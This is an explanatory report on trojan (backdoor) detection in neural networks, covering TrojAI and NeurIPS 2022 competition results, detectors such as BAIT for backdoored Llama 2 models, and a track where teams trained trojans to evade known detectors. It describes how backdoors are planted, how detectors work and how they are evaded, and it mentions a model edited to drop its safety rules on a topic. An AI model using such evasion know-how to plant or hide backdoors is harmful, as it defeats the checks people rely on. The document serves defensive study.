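The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature. With two words that score 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27, which is a blend that nobody could type. At a temperature of 0.1, the first word's weight is above 0.9999. Starting at a low temperature would make the search get stuck on a wrong word. DBS therefore lowers the temperature gradually, so the search begins with blends and ends with a real word.

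Reese and colleagues list these results for trigger inversion in the language rounds, with AUROC first and cross-entropy second.

| Round | Networks: training / test | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, March 2021 | 1,656 / 504 | 0.94 / 0.33 | 0.95 / 0.31 | – |
| Sentiment, April 2021 | 48 / 480 | 0.94 / 0.26 | 0.79 / 0.79 | – |
| Named entities, May 2021 | 192 / 384 | 0.92 / 0.30 | 0.83 / 0.51 | – |
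| Question answering, September 2021 | 120 / 360 | 0.92 / 0.31 | 0.84 / 0.60 | – |
| All three tasks, January 2022 | 210 / 420 | 0.92 / 0.33 | 0.75 / 0.59 | 0.85 / 0.48 |

Purdue's scores are close to its scores on images. The March 2021 results deserve little weight, because teams solved the round immediately and some of its supposedly clean networks were poisoned. The test team left the round out of its later analysis for these reasons.

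Good average scores also hid poor results on some triggers. In January 2022, the 25 best detectors had an average AUROC of 0.880, but they were right on only 32% of the networks trojaned with one kind of phrase trigger in the named entity task, and passed the rest as clean. In May 2021, detectors were right on 47% of the networks with one particular word trigger and on 90% of the others. In September 2021, they were right on 91% of the networks with single-word triggers and 77% of those with phrase triggers.

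Failures like these barely lower AUROC because it averages over all pairs of one trojaned and one clean network. The phrase trigger in the January 2022 round accounts for only about 17 test networks, or roughly 8% of the trojaned ones. Even if a detector ranked all of them below every clean network, its AUROC would fall by only about 0.08. An attacker who knew about the weakness would use that kind of trigger.

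### How weight analysis works

Weight analysis, which never runs the network, assumes that a planted behaviour leaves a statistical mark in the weights.

The last layer of a classifier gives a simple example. It has one row of weights for each class. A trigger that sends every input to one target class requires that class to accept a much wider range of features than the others do, so the weights in its row tend to add up to an unusually large sum. Researchers at UC San Diego add up each row and apply Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the full range. If five classes have row sums of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.0, then

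Q = (3.0 − 1.2) / (3.0 − 0.9) = 0.86

The usual 95% threshold for five values is 0.71, so the test flags the last class. With a class-conditional trigger, the target row is less likely to stand out because the trigger has to redirect only one class.

Most of the competition's weight detectors take many measurements and train a classifier to work out which ones matter. The International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) starts by computing features for each layer, such as the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation of its weights. It also computes norms, which measure the overall size of the weights, including the sum of their absolute values and the square root of the sum of their squares.

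Other features come from the singular values of the layer. A layer's weights form a matrix that stretches the signals passing through it by different amounts in different directions, and the singular values are the amounts. The stable rank condenses them into one number:

stable rank = (sum of the squared singular values) / (largest squared singular value)

A layer with singular values of 2, 2 and 2 has a stable rank of 12/4, or 3, because the three values are equal. If a trojan raised one of them to 6, the stable rank would fall to 44/36, or about 1.2. A real trojan would usually have a much smaller effect, spread over several layers, so the detector needs a trained classifier. ICSI passes its features to standard methods such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

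A second approach, linear weight classification, skips the summary statistics and compares the weights themselves. This raises the problem that the order of the neurons in a hidden layer is arbitrary. Suppose three weights in one network are 0.9, 0.2 and −0.5, and in another they are −0.5, 0.9 and 0.2. The networks may be doing exactly the same thing, with the neurons in a different order, but a classifier that compares the first weight with the first weight sees a large difference. Sorting each block of weights by size turns both lists into −0.5, 0.2, 0.9. (ICSI's features don't have this problem, because reordering the neurons of a layer changes neither its mean nor its singular values.)

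Sorting the weights discards their positions, so it helps only if those positions were meaningless. It raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 on digit classifiers from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, which started training from random weights. But it lowered the AUROC from 0.97 to 0.81 on TrojAI's question answering networks of August 2023, which started from published pre-trained networks.

For networks like these, a more useful step is to subtract the weights of a reference network, usually the published one that the trainers started from. Fine-tuning moves most weights only slightly, so the original values make up nearly all of a classifier's input. After the subtraction, only the changes remain, including any that the trojan caused. Subtraction raised the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.97 on the question answering networks and from 0.90 to 0.96 on the object detection networks of August 2022.

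The last step is a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. It multiplies each remaining weight x by a learned coefficient w, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

A network can have millions of weights, far more than the number of labelled networks, so the method first selects the useful ones. It picks the 25 blocks of weights that best separate clean from trojaned networks, and then up to 1,000 individual weights. It ranks the weights by how far each one's AUROC is from 0.5 when that weight is used alone as a detector. A weight with an AUROC of 0.1 is as useful as one with 0.9, because the classifier can give it a negative coefficient.

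### Scores for weight analysis in rounds 12 to 18

ICSI's detector had these results in seven consecutive rounds. The running time is the total for all the networks.

| Round | Task | Networks: training / test | AUROC | Cross-entropy | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | PDF malware | 120 / 120 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 10 minutes |
| 13 | Object detection | 121 / 185 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 34 hours |
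| 14 | LavaWorld | 238 / 238 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 10 minutes |
| 15 | Question answering | 120 / 240 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 50 minutes |
| 16 | LavaWorld, random lava | 222 / 296 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 17 minutes |
| 17 | Android malware | 120 / 120 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 12 minutes |
| 18 | Botnet traffic | 48 / 48 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 9 minutes |

Rounds 13 and 18, the two weak rounds, have similar AUROCs but different cross-entropies. Guessing a probability of 0.5 for every network gives a cross-entropy of 0.693. The round 13 detector did slightly better, at 0.64, while the round 18 detector did much worse, at 0.97, so it must have been confidently wrong about some networks.

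The figures for round 15, an AUROC of 0.95 and an average penalty of 0.09, are hard to reconcile. At that AUROC, the detector puts about one in twenty pairs of a clean and a trojaned model in the wrong order, and a detector that makes this many ranking errors can hardly have an average penalty as low as 0.09. One of the figures may be a mistake, or they may come from different submissions.

The test team had trouble predicting how difficult the Android round would be. To make the round hard, it tried existing detection methods on the networks in advance. The best had an AUROC of 0.87 overall and 0.62 against the most difficult way of choosing the trigger. ICSI and SRI then each scored 0.99, using different methods.

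Results also varied widely among detectors that analyse weights. SRI made histograms of each layer's weights and singular values and trained a neural network on them. This detector scored 0.67 in the PDF round, against ICSI's 0.99. A second SRI detector, which learned directly from the raw weights, scored 0.80. SRI tried it only in that round, where the networks are tiny, because the computation for ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights didn't fit in its graphics card's memory.

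ICSI's researchers also compared detection accuracy for networks of different sizes, with the same data and type of trigger, and found that accuracy fell as the networks grew. They think this is because a small network has no spare capacity, so a trojan has to change a few weights a lot, while in a large network it can be the sum of many tiny changes. They caution that larger networks also produce more features, so a detector needs more labelled networks to learn from, and that different architectures aren't strictly comparable.

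### Shrinking training sets

The test team released fewer labelled networks over time to push competitors towards methods that work without many examples. The first image round had 1,000 training networks and the first sentiment round had 1,656. Most rounds from 2022 and 2023 had between 120 and 240, and the two LLM detection rounds had 12 and 11. Reese and colleagues write that some rounds provided only one clean and one poisoned network, but their list of datasets includes only one round with two training networks, an LLM round on removing trojans rather than detecting them.

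The trend had exceptions. The test team repeated the botnet round in March 2024 with 384 training networks instead of 48, after randomising the network addresses in the data so that the classifiers couldn't rely on them.

The effect of smaller training sets on scores is hard to isolate because the tasks and triggers changed at the same time. The closest comparison is between the sentiment rounds of March and April 2021, when the training set shrank from 1,656 networks to 48. Purdue's AUROC stayed at 0.94. Indiana's fell from 0.95 to 0.79, and its cross-entropy rose from 0.31 to 0.79, which is worse than guessing would give. The comparison is weak, given the faults in the March round, but it fits how the methods work. A trigger inversion detector needs labelled networks mostly to set its thresholds, while a weight classifier has to learn from them what a trojan looks like.

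Weight analysis can fail badly on a small training set. Suppose a team has six clean and six trojaned networks and looks at a single weight that is unrelated to the trojan. There are 924 ways to choose which six of the twelve networks have the highest values, and two of them separate the groups perfectly, one with all the clean networks highest and one with all the trojaned networks highest. The chance that the weight separates the groups perfectly by luck is therefore 2/924, or about 0.2%. In a language model with 7 billion weights, about 15 million weights would do so by luck.

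Small training sets are less of a problem when the networks are small and alike. In a separate experiment with simple clothing-image classifiers, the linear method with sorted weights needed 20 training networks to reach an AUROC above 0.95.

### The two rounds on large language models

The April 2024 round had 12 training and 12 test networks, with no holdout set. They were versions of Llama 2, an LLM from Meta with 7 billion weights, and about half contained a trojan. Each trojan was meant to make the model respond to a trigger phrase with a fixed target text. The test team planted the trojan by fine-tuning the model on many examples that paired the same trigger with the same target, word for word.

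This method left an obvious trace. An LLM predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. One of the triggers was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and these three words appeared together far more often in the fine-tuning data than in ordinary text. As a result, when a prompt ended in "mercury", the fine-tuned model always continued with "laboratory thermometer". A detector could therefore supply only the first word of a trigger and let the model complete the rest.

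The same thing happened with the target text, which is what Purdue's detector, BAIT, looks for. It works as follows:

1. It takes a set of ordinary prompts and adds one token after each, as if the model had already begun its answer with it.
2. It computes which token the model considers most likely to come next, on average over all the prompts, and adds that one too.
3. It repeats this for the length of a sentence, and then starts again with another first token, until it has tried the whole vocabulary.
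4. It flags the model if some first token leads to a long continuation with a high average probability at every step.

In a clean model, how an answer continues depends heavily on the question, so the average probability of any particular next word is low. In a trojaned model, the first word of the target text leads to the rest of it regardless of the question. For example, nine further tokens with an average probability of 0.9 each have a combined probability of about 0.39, compared with about 1 in 2 million at 0.2 each. Because the first tokens of a real target don't always rank highest on a limited number of prompts, BAIT follows several candidates at each step and drops the ones that look unpromising.

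SRI's detector uses the completion effect more directly. It generates text from the model and computes a memorisation score for each way of splitting a sequence into a beginning x and an ending y:

MS(x, y) = P(x, y) × log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

The fraction is how often the model would produce the two parts together, divided by how often it would do so if they were unrelated. It is very large for "mercury" and "laboratory thermometer". A model that produces sequences with suspiciously high scores probably contains a trojan.

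Both detectors achieved an AUROC of 1.00 in the April round, with cross-entropies of 0.32 for Purdue and 0.28 for SRI. Every trojaned model therefore scored higher than every clean one, although the detectors gave only moderately confident probabilities. The test team later ran a revised version of the round, and BAIT again reached 1.00 on its first submission, without adjustment.

Twelve test networks are too few to show that the detectors are nearly always right. A detector that missed 39% of such trojans would still catch six out of six about once in 20 tries. Luck alone is unlikely to explain these scores, though, since a random ranking of six trojaned and six clean models would be perfect only once in 924 tries. The revised round is a helpful second test, but it used the same kind of trojan.

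In the October 2024 round, the test team tried to remove the flaw. The trigger was still a fixed word or phrase, but it no longer produced fixed text. The team used a Llama model to write training examples in which each question had a normal answer and a poisoned version. In one example, the trigger makes the model answer the question correctly and then add an advertisement for a fictional product related to the question. The trojaned models generalized from this training, writing advertisements that weren't in their training data and often fitted the question.

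This round had 11 training and 136 test networks, so a high score would mean much more than in April. Purdue's researchers write that BAIT won both LLM rounds. But Reese and colleagues leave the October round out of their table of trigger inversion results, and the perfect scores they report for BAIT are from the two versions of the April round. Without the October score, the reported win shows only that BAIT beat the other entries, which might have scored poorly.

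There is also reason to expect a lower score in October, because BAIT looks for a sentence that the model completes in the same way after every prompt, and the advertisements varied with the question. The trigger phrase was still fixed, so the completion effect may have persisted there, and a fixed opening, for example a standard lead-in to the advertisement, could also have revealed the trojan.

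The Purdue team also tested BAIT on more models of its own. Together with the 12 from TrojAI, BAIT scanned 122 open models and three of OpenAI's commercial ones, which the team had trojaned through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT's average AUROC was 0.98. These trojans again had fixed target texts, such as a line of propaganda or a command that deletes a database.

### Weight analysis against trigger inversion

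Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast, needs little compute, and works best on small networks when the detector has a reference set of similar ones. They found trigger inversion slower but more powerful, and particularly successful on larger networks. The table compares the AUROCs of two weight analysis methods with the results they list under trigger inversion. A dash means they list no result.

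| Round | ICSI weight features | Linear weight classifier | Listed as trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | – | 0.96 | 0.96 (Purdue) |
| Image classification, September 2022 | – | 0.99 | 0.86 (SRI) |
| PDF malware, December 2022 | 0.99 | – | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 (Purdue) |
| LavaWorld, July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 (SRI) |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.95 | 0.97 | – |
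| LavaWorld with random lava, August 2023 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 (SRI) |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | – | 0.99 (SRI) |
| Botnet traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | – | 0.71 (SRI) |
| LLMs, April 2024 | – | – | 1.00 (Purdue and SRI) |

The results support the first half of the verdict. Weight analysis did very well on the small malware and LavaWorld networks. It also did well on the pre-trained image and text networks, where a reference network was available and the clean networks were very similar. In the September 2022 image round, the linear method beat SRI's trigger inversion by a wide margin and was slightly ahead of the best other detector, at 0.96.

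Trigger inversion had its clearest success in the February 2023 object detection round, where Purdue's ODSCAN scored 0.93 and the linear method scored close to chance. An SRI detector based on how the weights would change in response to suspicious inputs scored 0.51. Only ten entries in this round met the test team's usual standard, all from the Purdue group, compared with 70 entries from ten teams in the first object detection round.

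The second half of the verdict, that trigger inversion copes better with size, has less support because trigger inversion and weight analysis were never compared on the largest networks. ICSI's published results end with round 18 and the linear method's with round 16, before the LLM rounds. In the botnet round, the last in which both approaches have a score, they did equally badly. The claim therefore depends on one object detection round, ICSI's experiment on network size and the absence of weight analysis from the LLM results.

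The label "trigger inversion" also fits some of these detectors only loosely. SRI's detector for the LavaWorld agents measures how strongly an agent's choices respond to small changes in each part of its view, without searching for a trigger. A clean agent is less likely to move towards a square if lava appears there, while a trojaned agent, which was rewarded for entering lava during training, lacks this aversion. The detector feeds these sensitivities to a classifier trained on labelled agents. It still scored 0.98 when SRI ran it without adjustment on the random-lava version. In the LLM round, BAIT looks for the attacker's target text, and SRI's detector looks for memorised sequences.

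Like trigger inversion, these detectors run the network and observe what it does. The competition supports the conclusion that examining behaviour worked across more kinds of network than examining weights alone, which is broader than the conclusion in the final report.

The speed advantage of weight analysis also depends on the network. If ICSI's running times cover the test networks of each round, its detector took about five seconds per PDF classifier and 12 seconds per question answering network. It took about 11 minutes per object detection network because it had to compute singular values for many weight matrices. ODSCAN needs a few hundred seconds per object detection network, so weight analysis was no faster there and much less accurate.

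A weight classifier returns a probability but no trigger, so its user can't check the result. Trigger inversion can return a pattern that the user can paste into a clean input to see whether the network misbehaves. Indiana's researchers suggest using weight analysis as a quick first screen and trigger inversion to confirm the suspicious cases. They note that an attacker who knows the method can adjust the weights to avoid detection.

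### The claim that LLMs defeat traditional detection

The final report's summary describes LLMs as a security crisis and states that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new attacks make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". Taken literally, this claim conflicts with the April 2024 round, in which two teams got perfect scores and found every trojan in models with 7 billion weights.

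The claim is more convincing if "traditional" means searching for the trigger itself. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 33 trillion possible three-token triggers, too many for any detector to try. The Purdue team adapted five existing methods that use optimisation to guide the search, including its own DBS, to look for the trigger and target together, and ran them on the same models as BAIT. Their average AUROC was 0.61, not far above chance, compared with 0.98 for BAIT. The team chose the settings for the five methods, which may have put them at a disadvantage, but the gap is large.

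BAIT avoids this search because it only has to try 32,000 possible first tokens of the target. Its success shows that detecting a trojan in an LLM can take a manageable amount of computation if the trojan has a fixed output. The same shortcut may not exist for other trojans, and the April round was particularly favourable because the way the test team planted the trojans made both the trigger and the target easy to extract.

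The subtler attacks in the summary's argument use abstract concepts or the context of a conversation as triggers. Reese and colleagues describe work in which researchers edited a language model's weights so that the topic of computer science, rather than any particular phrase, made the model drop its safety rules. A detector then has no fixed sequence of words to recover. Both of TrojAI's LLM detection rounds used fixed words or phrases as triggers, so the program's leaderboard scores can't confirm or refute its claim about these attacks.

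## The 2022 NeurIPS challenge: detecting and reconstructing planted trojans

The Trojan Detection Challenge at NeurIPS 2022 kept the triggers simple but trained the networks to make their trojans hard to find, whereas TrojAI's rounds became harder mainly because the triggers and tasks grew more varied. The challenge's website, Trojan Detection Challenge (2022), cites early work suggesting that standard trojans are easy to detect, and a later result that an attacker can build practically undetectable ones in simple cases. The organisers wanted to learn which finding better describes ordinary deep networks.

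The competition ran from July to November 2022 and offered $50,000 in prizes, funded by Open Philanthropy. Mazeika and colleagues count 193 teams, of which 70 submitted entries. Competitors downloaded the test networks without the answers, so unlike TrojAI's competitors, they could study the networks by hand. Each team could upload its predictions at most five times.

### Three tracks and four image collections

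Three tracks dealt with trojans that the organisers had planted.

| Track | Networks: training / validation / test | What the entrant predicts | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 | Whether the network contains a trojan | AUROC |
| Target label prediction | 500 / 500 / 1,000 | The trojan's target class | Accuracy |
| Trigger synthesis | 500 / 500 / 1,000 | The pixels that the trigger covers | Intersection over union |

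Half of the networks in the detection track contained a trojan. In two other tracks, every network contained one, and the entrants knew this. A fourth track asked teams to plant trojans that known detectors would miss.

The networks classify images from four public collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and GTSRB contains German traffic signs. The organisers used five-layer convolutional networks for the digits, wide residual networks (a larger convolutional design) for the photographs and vision transformers for the signs. Each collection accounted for a quarter of the networks, so a team in the detection track had 250 labelled networks per collection to learn from, 125 of them with a trojan.

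Half of the trojans in the detection track used a rectangular patch of random black and white pixels as the trigger, and the patch's size and position varied by network. The other half blended a random noise pattern into the whole image. The trigger synthesis track used only colour patches. Every trigger made the network classify images of any class as a single target class, which the organisers chose at random for each network.

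### Why published detectors had trouble

Random patches and noise are no harder to find than TrojAI's polygons and filters. The difficulty came from the training. Instead of training on poisoned data from scratch, the organisers took a finished clean network and fine-tuned it. In outline, the fine-tuning reduced the sum of four quantities:

1. the error on clean images;
2. the error on images with the trigger, where the target class counts as the right answer;
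3. a penalty for differing from clean networks;
4. the error on images with a wrong trigger, where the original class still counts as the right answer.

The first two plant an ordinary trojan. The third keeps the trojaned network similar to the clean ones, so a detector that compares the two groups has less difference to find. The fourth makes the trojan specific, meaning it responds to its own trigger but not to similar ones.

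Specificity matters because an ordinary trojan often responds to patches other than its planted trigger. The Trojan Detection Challenge's *Tracks* page describes a simple detector that pastes random triggers on ordinary images, averages the network's output probabilities and computes the entropy of the average, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. If the images contain all ten digits equally often, a clean network's average gives each digit a probability of about 0.1, for an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30. If random patches set off a trojan half the time, the target digit gets 0.55 and each of the others 0.05, and the entropy falls to 1.68. A specific trojan stays dormant, so the entropy stays near 2.30.

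Trojans that respond only to a specific trigger are probably harder to find by trigger inversion too. Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger in small steps, and a trojan that ignores near misses provides little to guide the search. Its test for small masks also works poorly on triggers that cover the whole picture, as it did on TrojAI's colour filters.

### MNTD, the meta-network baseline

The organisers compared the entries with three published detectors. Neural Cleanse and ABS search for triggers. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proposed the third, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), a meta-network that classifies a network using only its outputs on a few fixed images, called queries.

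The defender first needs many example networks for the same task. Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 trojaned ones for each task, using only 2% of the original training data. Since the defender doesn't know what trigger an attacker will choose, a program draws a random one for each trojaned network. It alters an image x to

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · ((1 − α) · t + α · x)

Here m marks the pixels that the trigger covers, t is its pattern and α is its transparency. A small m with α at 0 gives a solid patch, while an m that covers the whole image with α at 0.9 gives a faint overlay. The program also picks the target class and the share of poisoned images at random, so the collection covers many kinds of attack.

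The detector then works as follows:

1. It runs ten queries through an example network. A network with ten classes returns ten probabilities per query, which makes 100 numbers in all.
2. A small two-layer network turns these 100 numbers into a score for how likely a trojan is.
3. Training compares the score with the known answer and adjusts the two-layer network to reduce the error. It adjusts the pixels of the queries at the same time.

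The third step adjusts the queries' pixels with the same kind of optimisation that Neural Cleanse uses. The queries start as random noise, and training turns them into images on which clean and trojaned networks tend to produce different outputs. Random queries work less well because the two kinds of network behave alike on most inputs.

Once trained, MNTD needs only a network's outputs on the ten queries, not its weights. Xu and colleagues report an average AUROC above 0.97 on images, speech, electricity records and film reviews. On CIFAR-10, MNTD scored 0.92 for patches and 0.95 for blended patterns, compared with 0.54 and 0.57 for Neural Cleanse.

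These scores depend on having suitable example networks. *ArcGen* (2025) notes that networks with different architectures respond very differently to the same queries, especially when the detector was not trained on those architectures. MNTD also had fewer examples in the challenge than in its original experiments if the organisers limited it to the training set that entrants received, which has 250 networks per image collection rather than 4,096. The smaller training set may therefore have contributed to its low scores, along with the well-hidden trojans.

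### Detection scores

The table shows the three best entries and the baselines on the 1,000 test networks. The challenge gives AUROC as a percentage, so 99.98 is 0.9998 on TrojAI's scale.

| Entry | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| Exness | 99.98 |
| QCRI | 99.96 |
| HRI | 99.5 |
| Neural Cleanse | 73.7 |
| MNTD | 63.4 |
| ABS | 62.9 |

Pairing each of the 500 trojaned networks with each of the 500 clean ones gives 250,000 pairs to rank. Exness ranked about 50 of them in the wrong order, and MNTD about 91,500.

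The baselines are less solid than they appear in the table. In the competition forum post *Primary Round Concluded*, one of the organisers (mmazeika, 2022) explained that the team had written its own version of Neural Cleanse and adapted ABS to the challenge's networks. In late October, when the post appeared, the original researchers had not yet checked either implementation. Both methods also make little use of labelled networks, while the entrants had 1,000 to learn from.

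MNTD's score also varied with the sample of networks. When the organisers replaced the validation set in July, MNTD's AUROC was nine points lower on the new one, and they suspected chance differences in the triggers and targets they had drawn. A ten-point gap between two baselines therefore means little, but variation of this size can't account for the 26-point gap between Neural Cleanse and the winner.

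### How Exness detected the trojans

Three employees of Exness, an online trading company, formed the winning team. They computed simple summary statistics of the weights in each layer of a network, much as ICSI did in TrojAI. They then combined the statistics from all layers into one list of features and trained simple regressors (models that predict a number) on it.

A detector that took in every weight would have to find a pattern among a huge number of values with only 250 labelled examples per image collection. Using ten statistics for each layer instead reduces a five-layer network to 50 numbers, however many weights it has.

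Mazeika and colleagues report that this worked well for the MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks, but they don't list the GTSRB transformers. According to Exness' *What stands behind winning the Trojan Detection Challenge featured on the NeurIPS* (2022), the team developed three different solutions to the detection task during the competition. Most of the other winners also used different methods for different datasets and architectures. The near-perfect score therefore came from a set of specialised detectors, each with labelled networks of the right type to learn from, and nobody showed that a single method could do as well on all four datasets.

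The organisers also let teams label the hidden networks with their own best guesses and train on those, in reply to a question from Pavel Pleskov of the Exness team (pavel.pleskov, 2022, *Is training on validation set allowed (pseudo labelling)?*). Teams could sort the test networks into clusters too, although a user with one suspicious network has no such group to compare it with.

The Exness result shows that the trojaned networks differed from clean ones in their weights, and that fairly crude measurements were enough to detect the difference. The failure of published detectors therefore can't be explained by the two kinds of network being indistinguishable.

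### A mark of the trojan or of the training

Mazeika and colleagues suggest that it may be difficult to plant a trojan without leaving a large mark on the weights, which they call good news for defenders. But the trojaned networks had also gone through an extra stage of fine-tuning with unusual penalties, which the organisers describe for those networks only. A less encouraging explanation is that a detector trained on the labels may have learned to recognise the traces of that stage.

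Some evidence favours the first explanation. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021), which introduced the outlier test on the last layer's row sums, reports detecting every trojan on commonly used datasets, in a study of more than 700 networks and six types of trigger. The test doesn't learn from labelled networks, so it can't pick up quirks of how they were made. However, the study used standard trojans, in networks that hadn't been trained to resemble clean ones.

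*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* independently tested the 2022 networks. Huster and colleagues trained their linear classifier on 90% of the labelled networks and tested it on the rest, repeating this several times.

| Networks | AUROC, weights in original order | AUROC, sorted weights |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
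| GTSRB | 0.44 | 0.90 |

A second method found a strong mark in all four types of network, including the transformers. But it was trained on the same labelled networks the entrants used, so it can't distinguish a trojan's mark from that of the fine-tuning. The CIFAR-100 result is odd because the classifier separated those networks perfectly without sorting, even though they started from random weights. Many weights may have shifted in the same direction, which would show up in any order. Either planting a trojan or extra training might cause such a shift.

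Huster and colleagues also trained 400 small networks from scratch on pictures of clothing, with no extra stage of fine-tuning. Some were clean, and others were trojaned with one of two triggers, a checkerboard or a watermark. The researchers trained the classifier on clean networks and those with one trigger, then tested it on clean networks and those with the other. With sorted weights, the AUROC was between 0.83 and 1.0. In these networks, the mark did not come from fine-tuning or depend on the particular trigger.

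However, the challenge shows how easily a collection of networks can acquire an accidental mark. In July 2022 a participant found a loophole in the validation networks, and the organisers responded with a new rule, announced in *Addition to the competition rules & new validation set* (mmazeika, 2022). The rule banned features that are plainly side effects of how the networks were prepared, such as the count some networks keep of the image batches processed in training, which extra fine-tuning would normally raise. It allowed every feature derived from the trained weights, so participants could have used a side effect that showed up there.

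Weight detectors can also succeed for reasons that nobody understands. Huster and colleagues found that the overall size of the weights in TrojAI's September 2022 image networks overlapped so much between clean and trojaned networks that a threshold on it did no better than chance, although a network that reacts strongly to a small trigger might be expected to have larger weights. Yet a random forest trained on the size of the weights in each layer was right 64% of the time. The layers therefore carry some information about the trojan, but the expectation of larger weights doesn't explain what it is. Such a signal may be of little use elsewhere, as shown by the linear classifier's collapse in TrojAI's February 2023 object detection round, where the training and test networks came from different distributions.

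*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) provides a clearer example, using small language models. Its detector compares the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights and raises an alarm above a threshold. The researchers first measured false alarms only on clean models that they had trained in the same way. They then added two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of the steps taken in training), and both scored just above the threshold. Rescaling the changes to a common size reduced the false alarms from two in six clean models to none, and the detector still flagged all 50 trojaned models in that test. The trojans did change the weights in a detectable way, but the detector had also been responding to how the models were trained.

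The same may well be true of the 2022 networks. The clothing experiment makes it unlikely that fine-tuning explains everything, but it could explain part of the gap between a good score and 99.98. Entrants could have tested this by fine-tuning some clean networks in the same way, without a trigger, and counting how many the detector flagged, but the rules barred them from training additional networks. The organisers wanted to keep teams with more computers from gaining an advantage, and they enforced the rule through an honour system and a manual check of the winners' code. They changed the insertion method for a final round in November, but only on digit networks.

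### Naming the target class and locating the trigger

The target label track offers some evidence on the same question. Every network in it had gone through the same fine-tuning, so traces of that stage could not distinguish a trojan that targets "3" from one that targets "7". To identify the target class, a method had to find something specific to the trojan, and the best entries identified the class correctly almost every time.

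| Entry | Target class accuracy (%) | Intersection over union (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HRI | 98.6 | 28.4 |
| PurdueRutgers | 96.2 | 28.1 |
| Exness | 95.5 | 11.1 |
| Neural Cleanse | 55.7 | 6.6 |
| ABS | 41.6 | – |
| MNTD | 28.6 | 5.5 |

Guessing would be right at most one time in ten, so even MNTD, which the organisers had modified to output a class, extracted some information. HRI classified about 986 of the 1,000 test networks correctly. This shows that the trojans were recoverable, but not that the Exness detector relied on them, because the leading teams used other methods for this task. PurdueRutgers combined K-Arm with PixelBackdoor, another trigger inversion method, and HRI and Exness also used trigger inversion in part.

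Trigger synthesis was much harder. For each network, the entrant marked the pixels that it believed the patch covered. The score, intersection over union (IoU), compares the marked area with the true one:

IoU = (pixels in both areas) / (pixels in at least one of the areas)

Suppose the true patch is a 6 × 6 pixel square and the entrant marks a square of the same size, but two pixels too far to the right and two too low. The squares share 4 × 4 = 16 pixels and together cover 36 + 36 − 16 = 56, so the IoU is 16/56, or 28.6%. A guess that misses the patch entirely scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100%. Marking an entire 32 × 32 picture would score 36/1,024, or 3.5%, so the baselines did little better than that on patches of this size.

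The example is close to the winning average of 28.4%, but that average could also come from a mix of accurate guesses and complete misses. Mazeika and colleagues report that HRI's masks overlapped the true patch most of the time, while MNTD's often missed it. Part of the contrast with the 98.6% comes from the measure, since an error of two pixels lowers IoU sharply, whereas a target class is either right or wrong.

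A perfect score may also be out of reach because planting one trigger can create others by accident, and a method that finds one of those gets no credit. The organisers argue that their training reduced this problem by teaching the networks to ignore wrong triggers. If they are right, most of the shortfall reflects how hard the patch is to find.

The track also asked only for the position and shape of the trigger, not its colours. To confirm a trojan by pasting the trigger on a clean image, a user would still have to find the trigger's colours, because these networks had been trained to ignore patches with the wrong ones.

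## Trojans built to escape known detectors

The fourth track of the 2022 challenge asked teams to plant trojans instead of finding them. Published detectors do well on ordinary trojans, but an attacker who has read how they work can design a trojan to evade them. The organisers wanted to see how much this helps the attacker. In November, for the final round, they gave the detection teams 1,000 networks made with one team's method.

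### The evasive trojans track

Each team received 200 clean networks trained on the MNIST digits and a list of 200 attack specifications. Each specification gave a trigger and a target class, such as a patch of noise near the lower left corner and the digit 7. For every specification, the team trained a network with that trojan by any method, and it uploaded the weights of all 200. The server rejected an upload if the average attack success rate was below 97%, so a team couldn't escape detection with weak trojans that rarely worked.

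The server mixed the uploaded networks with 200 clean ones that the teams had not seen and ran three detectors on them. The first was MNTD, the meta-network that classifies a network by its outputs on a few learned images. The second used the networks' accuracy. The third was the specificity detector, which pastes random triggers on images and checks whether a network's outputs concentrate on one class. An entry's score was the highest AUROC that any of the three reached, and the lowest score won, so a team had to evade all three detectors.

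The server trained MNTD on the team's own submission, an advantage that a detector seldom has in practice. The server split the 200 trojaned networks into five parts, trained MNTD on four of them together with clean networks, tested it on the remaining part, and averaged the results over the five possible test parts. Each test therefore used a detector trained on 160 trojaned networks that the same team had made by the same method.

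The teams had full knowledge of the detectors. The limit of five test submissions applied here too, and in *Test phase has started*, mmazeika (2022) told entrants that the leaderboard would stay private for at least a week. The post also noted that the starter kit contained code for scoring one's own networks, so teams could practise offline as often as they wanted.

Mazeika and colleagues give these scores on the test set:

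| Entry | Highest AUROC of the three detectors (%) |
|---|---|
| Di Tang | 49.3 |
| NJUST | 52.6 |
| HRI | 54.2 |
| Organisers' evasive trojans | 73.9 |
| Standard trojans | 94.1 |

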